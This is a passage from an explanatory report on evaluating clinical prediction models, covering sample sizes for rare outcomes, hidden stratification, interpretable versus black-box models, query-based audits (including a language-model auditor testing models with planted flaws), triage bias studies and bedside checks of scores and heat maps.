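where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. At a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cancers. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the hospital needs about 41,000 screening examinations to find that many.

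Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, derive the same formula and generally suggest a confidence interval no wider than ten points, or a margin of five. An expected sensitivity of 90% would require 139 cancers, while halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the requirement from 246 to 984. Collecting enough cases is much easier for sepsis. If 2% of encounters involve sepsis, 12,300 encounters would provide 246 cases.

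The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the hospital eventually learns of every cancer, including those the model missed. It also fails when s is 100%, because the margin is then zero however few patients the hospital has checked. Whittle and colleagues warn that the approximation is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 100%.

### What the published guidance asks for

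For years, the usual advice was to include a minimum number of events, meaning patients who have the condition or outcome. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. With 100 cancers and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

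Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider that advice only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and its patients. They simulated tests of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, assuming its predictions were perfectly calibrated. Each test used 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests. Such a test could easily lead a hospital to reject a good model or keep a bad one.

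Their method is to decide how precisely to estimate each measure of accuracy, calculate the sample each one needs, and use the largest. For the COVID-19 model, this was 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Calibration needed the most patients, as it usually does. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that 100 events were enough to estimate one model's AUROC fairly well, with a confidence interval 0.09 wide on average. The interval for the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks rise in step with observed ones, was 0.46 wide with 100 events and still 0.33 wide with 200.

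Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, also calculate how many patients a study needs to detect that a model's performance differs from a target value, such as a hospital's minimum standard. All these calculations concern the whole patient population. A hospital that applies even the old minimum of 100 events to dissections alone needs 20 years of data.

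### Proving that a model reduces missed cancers

Comparing two ways of screening takes far more patients than measuring one. Suppose the true rates of interval cancer are the ones Gommers and colleagues found in MASAI, 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. A new trial wants an 80% chance (its power) of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of women in each group is

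n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 0.84 is the multiplier for 80% power. The first term is 7.84, the term in brackets is about 0.0033, and the squared difference is 0.000000044. The answer is about 590,000 women in each group, who would have roughly 910 interval cancers with the model and 1,040 without it.

MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group. If the true difference equals the observed one, a trial of that size would detect it only about 13% of the time. MASAI was large enough to detect a halving of the rate from 1.76, which takes about 27,000 women in each group. These figures assume equal groups, complete follow-up and a single analysis at the end. A hospital that compares its interval cancers before and after installing a model has far fewer women, and its patients and radiologists may also have changed.

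### Patient groups

A hospital that wants the same five-point margin for one group of patients needs 246 cancers in that group. If the group accounts for 5% of cancers, the hospital needs 4,920 cancers overall, which would take 820,000 screening examinations at the usual rate. Showing that sensitivity is 80% in one group and 75% in another takes about 1,100 cancers in each.

Real test sets are much smaller. *KAISEN* (2026) audits clinical risk models for fairness across 78 patient groups. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. With 500 patients per group, the audit would detect a true five-point gap on its fairness measure only 9% of the time. *KAISEN* reports that 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, which none of the 78 groups had. But power in its simulations was 73% at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the real requirement is probably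 closer to 10,000.

Even a sample that meets the published minimum can contain very few people from a minority. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury with a recommended minimum of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

When an audit finds "no significant difference" between groups with few cases, it was usually too small to detect a difference if there was one. Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. A hospital that compares 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the model works equally well for all of them.

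### Failures in subtypes that nobody labelled

A hospital can sort its results by age or ethnicity because staff record them, but some groups of patients can be identified only from the images. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

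| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

A patient with a drain is already being treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and would benefit most from an alert. This was not visible in the overall figure because treated patients made up four fifths of the cases.

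Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a single label such as "pneumothorax" covers several distinct kinds of case and the model performs badly on one of them. They also found it in a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994, which detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only about 90% of the 38 subtle ones. With so few subtle fractures, the true figure could plausibly be from about 76% to 96%. Hidden stratification doesn't always matter. Another model did badly on worn joints in limb X-rays, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to harm anyone because worn joints are rarely urgent.

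Specialists can look for such subtypes by labelling the test cases in more detail beforehand, but they find only the subtypes they think of. They can also search the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains, though a rare subtype may produce too few errors to form a pattern. Third, they can use software to group images that the model represents internally in similar ways, then compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, which would have given an auditor reason to suspect the drains. On the limb X-rays, the groups differed very little.

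*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why grouping cases by a network's internal representation can fail. Training makes the network less sensitive to variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences between scanners, so the representation may contain little trace of the difference that causes the errors. Hospitals usually can't try this method on a closed product because they see only the final score. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically important failures often don't match the patient details available to developers, so a breakdown by recorded groups can look reassuring even when the model fails on a subtype.

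### Rare cancers in pathology models

Newer pathology models learn general features of tissue from very large collections of slides, which may help with cancers that have few examples. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* reports that a detector built on one of these models, Virchow, reached an AUROC of 0.95 across nine common and seven rare cancers. It also outperformed some single-tissue models on certain rare variants. The review *Deep Learning Image Processing Models in Dermatopathology* gives the detector's AUROC for the rare cancers alone as 0.937.

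The AUROC of 0.937 is encouraging, but it is an average over seven cancers and doesn't show how many cases the model would miss at the threshold a laboratory would use. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* reports that the test set contained 6,142 specimens and that how well such models identify subtypes varies considerably between tissues.

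*A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) compares several models on slides prepared during surgery, and its results show how much a summary figure can leave out. In one group of patients, a model called CHIEF classified 96.9% of cases correctly. But at a threshold that caught 90% of the positive cases, its specificity was only 28.8%, so it would have wrongly flagged about seven in ten of the negative ones. Its AUROC was 0.914, with a confidence interval from 0.807 to 1.000, which ranges from moderately good to perfect performance.

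Buyers should also check what a developer means by "rare". The same study defines it by estimated yearly cases and counts cervical cancer as rare, at 13,360 cases a year. A cancer with a few dozen cases a year is a much harder test. Some studies also measure subtyping rather than detection. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) tests whether models can sort known tumours into subtypes, including 30 kinds of brain tumour and several childhood cancers. A model could do that well and still miss a rare tumour in a biopsy where nobody suspected one.

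### Getting more cases

Hospitals can pool their results. Sixty hospitals that each see five dissections a year would collect 300. Each can run the same analysis and share only the counts, without exchanging patient records. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way, with 7,401 sepsis encounters from four health systems. At a sensitivity of 60%, the 32 Asian patients with sepsis at Michigan would give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the 198 across all four systems would reduce it to about seven.

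Pooling cases assumes that the model works about the same at every hospital. If it missed all five dissections at one of the 60 hospitals and none at the others, the pooled sensitivity would be 98.3%, and staff at the hospital with the problem might be falsely reassured. Each hospital should therefore see its own count beside the total, even though that count is too small to prove much.

A shared registry of misses takes less work for its members. Hospitals report each missed case, and a pattern that looks like bad luck at one site may become obvious across twenty. But a registry doesn't record the total number of cases, so it can't show how often they are missed. Twelve missed dissections could be out of 20 or 2,000, and hospitals that look harder for misses will report more. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings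 of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using them to estimate how common a side effect is.

Researchers can also use an enriched test set, which has a much higher share of rare cases than a hospital would normally see. A set of 300 rare cancers and 700 clear examinations can measure sensitivity without 50,000 screenings. It can't measure PPV, because cancer is far more common in the set than in a screening clinic. At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the PPV would be 77% in the set but less than 5% in the clinic. The set also leaves out tumours that were never diagnosed, so measured sensitivity can be higher than it would be in the clinic. A vendor that obtains the set can train its model on it, which would make the test worthless.

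Statisticians can also use Bayesian analysis to borrow information from similar patients. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each miss rate was before the new data arrived, and update it with local cases. Suppose the urgency model missed about 10% of dissections elsewhere. The hospital gives that evidence the weight of 20 patients, 2 missed and 18 caught, then adds its own five catches. The estimated miss rate becomes 2 in 25, or 8%, with an upper limit of about 18% instead of 45%. But the upper limit was already about 23% before the hospital added its own cases, so most of the reassurance comes from other hospitals. If nurses at this hospital record blood pressure less often, the borrowed evidence may not apply, and five local cases are too few to show whether it does.

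Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how strongly the prior affects the result when no events have been observed. In one example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues stand out on a scan. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, while a prior based on the known risk of an older agent gives 0.11%. They still prefer the Bayesian approach, because it uses everything doctors know and because a worst-case figure can mislead when used in a further calculation. For example, a newborn was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% when calculated from the worst-case false-positive rate, but about 5% when calculated from their best estimate of that rate.

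Simulated cases are the easiest way to get a large sample. A hospital could write 300 triage records describing dissections with unusual symptoms, or add artificial tumours to clear scans, and count how many the model flags. Any cases it misses give the hospital something specific to investigate. Correct flags are less useful, because the rule of three applies only to cases that represent the patients who actually arrive, and invented records cover only the presentations their author thought of.

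### Reading every miss

A hospital will miss few cases of a rare condition, so it can examine each one. For a missed dissection, a doctor would check what the nurse entered, which readings were missing, how the score changed, how far it was below the threshold, and the final diagnosis. The number of misses doesn't show how serious they were. In the prostate study, the model missed 5 of 105 cancers at the laboratory that supplied its training slides and 7 of 99 at one outside site. The rate was lower at the first laboratory, but two of the five cancers missed there were in the most aggressive of the five grades, while all seven missed at the outside site were in the lowest three.

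Review can also show whether a miss was excusable. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* tested a model on slides from Mohs surgery, which removes skin cancer layer by layer. At one hospital, the model missed cancer on 22 slides. Specialists found only tiny areas of tumour on 6 of them, but the tumour was clearly visible on the other 16. The researchers suspected differences in scanners, in how the laboratory cut the tissue, and in the age of the slides, but they could not confirm the cause, a common problem with neural networks.

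Reading the misses doesn't show how often a failure occurs. If four of five missed patients had no chest pain, that could be an important clue, or it could only reflect that most patients with dissections at that hospital have no chest pain. The reviewer needs to compare the missed patients with similar patients whom the model caught.

### What a hospital can claim after a clean year

Suppose the emergency department sees five dissections in a year and the model flags all of them. A model that missed half of all dissections would flag all five only once in 32 such years, so the department has fair evidence that its model is not that bad. But a model that missed one in five would flag all five 33% of the time, and one that missed one in ten would do so 59% of the time, so the department can't claim that either miss rate is unlikely.

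The upper limit falls slowly as years are added. After five years and 25 cases without a miss, it is about 11%, provided that the model, its threshold and the way staff record data have not changed. If the vendor releases a new version every year, the department has to restart the count with each release or assume that the new version is no worse.

After its first year, a breast screening service that screened 5,000 women, with 6 cancers per 1,000, would have about 30 cancers. Even if it knows of no misses, it can't apply the 10% limit yet, because its interval cancers have not had time to surface.

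The emergency department could state in its annual report that the model flagged all five dissections it knows of, but that the true miss rate could be as high as 45%. The report should also explain how the department searched for missed dissections among patients it had sent home, because without that search even 45% is too optimistic.

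## Examining what the model computes

A hospital that sees five aortic dissections a year needs decades of outcome data to measure how often its model misses them, but it can check in an afternoon how the model scores an invented patient with symptoms of one. If staff can choose the inputs and see the scores, they can look for patterns that make no medical sense before any patient is harmed. Tests against outcomes will miss some of these patterns because the patterns hold true for past patients.

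### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

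The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and a low score could have sent these patients home without that treatment. If 5 of 100 asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 15 would die at home, a model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on past patients. But a hospital that sent all 100 home because of that score would have ten more deaths. Local validation would not have caught this, because the recorded outcomes already include the effect of the treatment.

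The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression, even though its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

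Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a risk of 20% to about 8%. Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. The model also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, which appeared as coloured maps. The asthma graph showed a lower risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that these patients, too, had been treated earlier or more aggressively.

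This transparency did not reduce accuracy here. The additive model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to follow.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation of a black box is a separate, simpler account of it, and a clinician can't tell when the explanation doesn't match the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out her proposed rule that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. If regulators adopted the rule,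 hospitals would probably rarely be able to use black boxes for such decisions.

Her argument is strong for models that use chart entries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model on the same stroke patients. On later patients, the logistic regressions had an AUROC of 0.794 and the neural networks 0.789 to 0.791. A hospital buying a sepsis model could reasonably ask the vendor for the same comparison.

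Critics reply that transparency can reduce accuracy. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, many real problems don't suit models that people can read directly. The paper also cites an argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's rule. An additive model works when each input means something by itself, as age and asthma do, but the brightness of one pixel in a mammogram means almost nothing, and moving a tumour a few millimetres changes thousands of pixels. Rudin's rule covers images too, since her examples include computer vision, but any loss of accuracy would matter. If a readable mammography model caught 74 of 100 cancers and a black box caught 80, choosing the readable model would delay diagnosis for six more women. A buyer can judge that trade-off only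 if someone has tested both models on the same images.

### Testing a model with invented patients

A hospital that has to use a black-box model can still probe it if staff have query access, meaning they can send the model chosen inputs and see its outputs.

Staff can start by varying one input. If the sepsis model uses blood lactate, they can raise the 74-year-old man's lactate from 1 to 6 and leave the rest of his chart alone. His score should go up. They then make the same change in several thousand stored charts and average the results, because an input can affect some patients' scores more than others'. In the pneumonia project, this test would have shown that adding asthma to a chart lowered the predicted risk. Linked entries have to change together, however. If staff remove an asthma diagnosis but leave the asthma inhaler on the chart, that combination may have been rare in the training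 data, and the score may be meaningless.

Without patient outcomes, it is harder to find groups whose risk the model underestimates. The auditor fits a simple additive model, in which each input has one fixed effect, to the black box's scores and looks for groups whose black-box scores are well below the additive model's. Suppose being over 80 normally adds 0.8 to the log-odds and confusion adds 1.0, but confused patients over 80 get only 0.8 more in total, which is 1.0 less than the additive model predicts. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a program can check all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. This check can't establish that a low score is wrong without outcomes, because the two risks may overlap in real patients.

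The auditor looks for sudden steps by raising age one year at a time and plotting the average score. A patient's risk doesn't jump on their 70th birthday, so a large jump in the score at that age suggests a fault. Small steps are normal in models built from decision trees, which split patients at cut points.

In a label swap, an auditor changes a detail that shouldn't affect the result, such as the patient's insurance, and compares the two scores. With a language model, the auditor should first send the same record several times, because the model's answer can vary by chance. An unchanged score does not prove that the model treats two groups equally, because a postcode or the number of past visits can stand in for the label.

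### A blinded audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang tested how well this kind of probing works by hiding flaws in models and checking whether an auditor found them. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s and recorded 25 suitable inputs, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure. They trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes, which gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each clean model and planted one flaw in each copy, for a total of 32 models.

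The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send invented patients to each model and get back the log-odds, but it couldn't see the model's weights or files. It audited every model three times without knowing that anyone had planted flaws, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to look for the same flaws by querying the models.

| Planted flaw | Example | Language model | Script |
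|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted group | Women who have lost half their field of vision score 1.0 too low | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the risk | 21 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps by 1.0 above age 69 | 24 of 24 runs | 8 of 8 models |

The language model found the flaw in 23 of 24 models (96%; 95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). It ran three times on each model, and the three runs always agreed. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal.

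The script found all 24, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave it a list of ten established risk factors. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, but the model had to supply the medical knowledge itself. The script would have caught the asthma pattern only if someone had put asthma on the list.

The language model listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. To pass this check, a reported step or group generally had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average.

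| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: present for only some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

60% of the checkable reports failed, mostly because they described small but real effects. Liu and Yang devised the three categories of failure after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

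When the language model found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. This order is less useful to a hospital, which doesn't know whether its model has a serious flaw. On models without a planted flaw, 21 of the 24 runs reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not in the model. A program should therefore check each report before a doctor spends time on it, which requires only more queries.

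The language model in the audit wrote a formula to imitate each model, and on average these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds. Liu and Yang repeated the audit on two neural networks with the weights available, and the formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% when the language model could only send queries. For models like these, being able to send queries may be more useful to a hospital than having a copy of the weights. However, the formulas were hard to read, with a median of 128 terms.

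An accurate description of what a model computes doesn't establish what is true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

A hospital should probably expect less than 96% with a commercial product. Most of the planted flaws were large, and all were of kinds named in the prompt, so the study doesn't show how often an auditor would find a fault nobody had described. Liu and Yang used only one auditor and one dataset. The dataset is public, so the trial's results may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data. Each of the 25 inputs was a number or a yes-or-no entry with a clear meaning, unlike a nurse's free-text note or an X-ray.

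### Changing one detail in emergency records

Free text is harder to probe because the same fact can be written in many ways. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how a team led by Philip Jarrett probed three open-source language models using emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. The researchers paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked the models which to see first. With neutral records, the models chose the right patient much more often than chance. The researchers then added details to the records and checked whether the answers changed.

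Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that researchers made 221,556 comparisons using 18 kinds of patient detail. Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor turned the models' choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift. Results varied widely between models, so a hospital can't assume that its own model will behave the same way.

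Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every pair, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some pairs differed in facts as well as tone, which makes the two effects hard to separate. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a different and arguably more dangerous situation. But recent injecting raises the risk of serious infection, so it is a poor reason to move a patient down the queue.

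This study used patient outcomes as well as queries to the model. Changing a detail about a patient can show that the model's answer changes, but the researchers needed to know who later deteriorated before they could call the change harmful. They tested the model on pairs of patients, whereas a triage nurse has to rank everyone in the waiting room.

### ChatGPT Health and the forced letter

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer product, so its users are patients at home, not triage nurses. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* described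 the resulting 960 responses as 960 scenarios.

According to a widely reported result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health made this error in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It did not make the error in any of 128 other responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection.

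The label swaps showed no significant effect of race. Among urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. The confidence interval is so wide that the odds of under-triage for Black patients could be half those for white patients or more than seven times as high. Playing down the symptoms had a clearer effect. In cases where two urgency levels were acceptable, it raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, and TechTarget reports that the shift was towards less urgent care.

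According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The prompts did require a single letter from A to D as the answer and did not allow clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other language models on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases in four formats.

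| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

None of the free-text answers scored as under-triage recommended anything slower than the 24–48-hour category. Many recommended a same-day appointment, and going to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scoring had to reduce that advice to a single letter, which explains part of the difference between 21% and 50%, though the models may also have given different advice in the two formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that it avoids under-triage. A hospital that tests a language model for triage should use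 the wording, answer format and follow-up questions that its nurses will use.

### Shortcuts in text and images

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the condition in the training data but isn't a sign of it. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut in a model that used notes from 1,956 spine surgery stays to predict which patients would go home the next day. The model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation, "dc". The notes were written before the discharge, but doctors had already recorded their plans in them, so the model was partly repeating the doctors' decisions.

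Image models can learn shortcuts from anything in the picture. Suppose a cancer centre and a screening clinic supply X-rays for training, and each prints its own mark in the corner. Far more of the cancer centre's patients have cancer, so a model can gain accuracy by recognising the mark. Chest drains may have served as a similar shortcut in the pneumothorax study.

A model can score well by relying on a shortcut, such as ink on the skin. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mole photographs, 200 show melanoma. Dermatologists had circled suspicious moles in ink, marking 160 of the melanomas and 80 of the 800 harmless moles. A model that detected only ink would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a GP's surgery where nobody draws on the skin, the same model would miss every melanoma.

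Query tests are harder on images because no single input records whether there is ink on the skin. The auditor has to edit many pixels to remove the ink, and the edit may leave a blur or an edge that itself affects the score. To check for this, the auditor can erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture and compare the scores. It is better to use unedited pictures, for instance photographs of the same 50 moles before and after a dermatologist marks them. An equivalent test of two mammography machines would expose women to extra radiation, because each woman would have to be scanned on both.

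An auditor can also cover the mole and give the model only the surrounding skin. If the score stays high, the model is relying on something other than the mole. But each of these tests checks for a shortcut that somebody already suspects. Nobody can list everything that might appear in a photograph, so an auditor can't test images exhaustively the way a program can test every pair of 20 chart entries.

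### Who can send queries

Whether a hospital can run these tests depends on the product and the contract. Open-source language models, like the ones in Jarrett's study, are the easiest to test because a hospital can run them on its own computers and send as many queries as it likes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell API access to their general models, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used this access for their tests. ChatGPT Health was more restrictive. Ramaswamy's team used its website and couldn't choose the model version, and the product wasn't available in Australia, where Fraile Navarro works.

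Liu and Yang note that commercial prediction models are often available only through an interface that returns predictions. That is enough for an audit like theirs if the vendor lets the hospital submit large numbers of invented patients. A sepsis model inside a record system may score only the charts already stored there. If the hospital has a test copy of the system with the model running, staff can enter invented patients by hand, but they will manage dozens of queries, not thousands. The disclosures that FDA recommends and the EU's AI Act requires do not include query access, so a hospital has to negotiate it. The contract should give access to the same version that scores real patients, provide unrounded scores, and allow a new round of tests after every update.

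A vendor with a secret formula has a commercial reason to refuse to let a hospital query its model, because the answers can reveal the formula. In a logistic regression, raising one input by one unit changes the log-odds by exactly that input's weight. A hospital that received unrounded scores could therefore recover all the weights with one query per input plus one for the constant. The vendor could instead offer to run the hospital's audit script on its own computers and return only the results, but the hospital would then have to trust that the vendor had tested the version the hospital uses.

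## Judging one patient's prediction at the bedside

A nurse who gets a sepsis alert for the 74-year-old man has no time to audit the model. She can check the score, and the list of contributing factors if there is one, against the patient's condition. This lets her find several kinds of error within minutes, but it can't establish that the score is right.

### Four checks that take minutes

The nurse should first make sure the score is based on this patient's data. If someone put his name on another patient's blood sample, the model has combined data from two people. With an image model, she would check the name, the date and the side of the body marked on the image.

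A clinician can check the inputs behind a patient's score. The chart may contain a blood pressure from four hours ago, or a pulse of 180 that somebody typed instead of 80. She can retake both and look at the score again once the model recalculates. If the score drops below the alert threshold, a bad reading probably caused the alert. Missing inputs are harder to notice, because the software may have filled in a value without marking it. Errors that lower a score are also less likely to be noticed, since no alert prompts anyone to check.

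The model may not suit the patient. Someone on dialysis has abnormal kidney results every day, and a sepsis model trained without such patients may count those results as a sign of organ failure. DERM, the skin model, isn't suitable for moles on the palms and soles. Staff can check exclusions like these in seconds if the hospital displays them beside the score instead of leaving them in the manual.

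Finally, the doctor can combine the score with the examination. In the invented emergency department, about 30% of flagged patients have sepsis, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the doctor finds something three times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it, the odds rise to 1.29, a probability of about 56%. A finding only a fifth as common in patients with sepsis would instead lower the probability from 30% to about 8%. This works only if the finding is new information. If the model has already used the man's fever, counting it again exaggerates his risk. The most useful findings are those missing from the chart, such as mottled skin or his daughter's account of how he was yesterday.

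### Why one patient cannot prove a risk wrong

Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% risk of sepsis and he develops it. The prediction may still be correct, because if the model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with that score will develop sepsis. One patient's outcome can prove a predicted risk wrong only if that risk was exactly 0% or 100%.

A single patient's outcome is weak evidence about a model's accuracy. Suppose one model gives a patient a 10% risk of sepsis, a second gives him 40%, and he develops it. That outcome is four times as likely under the second model's prediction as under the first's, but a hospital needs many such patients to have strong evidence, which is why it measures calibration on groups.

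Two models can give the same patient different risks and both be perfectly calibrated. Take 100 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis. One model uses only age and gives them all 20%. Another also uses blood lactate, giving 10% to 50 patients, of whom 5 develop sepsis, and 30% to the other 50, of whom 15 do. The first model gives a man with high lactate a 20% risk, and the second gives him 30%. The second model is more useful because it separates the patients better, but his outcome can't show that either figure was wrong. The reference label records only whether he had sepsis, and no test reveals what his risk was beforehand.

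### How software draws a heat map

Many products show an explanation with the score. For images, this is usually a heat map, which colours the regions that affected the score most.

An image network reduces a picture, layer by layer, to a coarse grid. Each cell holds numbers that measure how strongly various patterns appear in that part of the picture. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how much the score for a condition would change if each pattern became slightly stronger. It multiplies each pattern's strength by that change, adds up the results in each cell, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to cover the picture.

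Stretching the map to fit the X-ray makes it look more precise than it is. The Decoder reports that the maps in one comparison with radiologists were 14 by 14 pixels, enlarged to fit X-rays of about 2,000 by 2,000. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each pixel of the original map would be 2.5 cm wide, which is larger than many early tumours.

A heat map shows which parts of the image the score was sensitive to, but not why the network reached that score. A red patch over the lower left lung could come from pneumonia, an old scar or a wire lying across the chest. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in general but concede this limitation for images. A doctor may recognise a kidney in the highlighted area, but nobody knows whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else there.

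In some networks, the score is the average of the numbers in the grid, apart from a fixed constant, and the map shows those same numbers as colours. If four cells hold 0, 0, 2 and 6, the score is 2. A doctor who treats the map as support for the score is counting the same evidence twice.

### Dividing the credit between two blood tests

For models that use chart entries, the explanation is usually a list of factors with a number beside each. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, describes the two main methods. LIME fits a simple formula that approximates the model for patients very similar to this one. SHAP divides the score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain among players.

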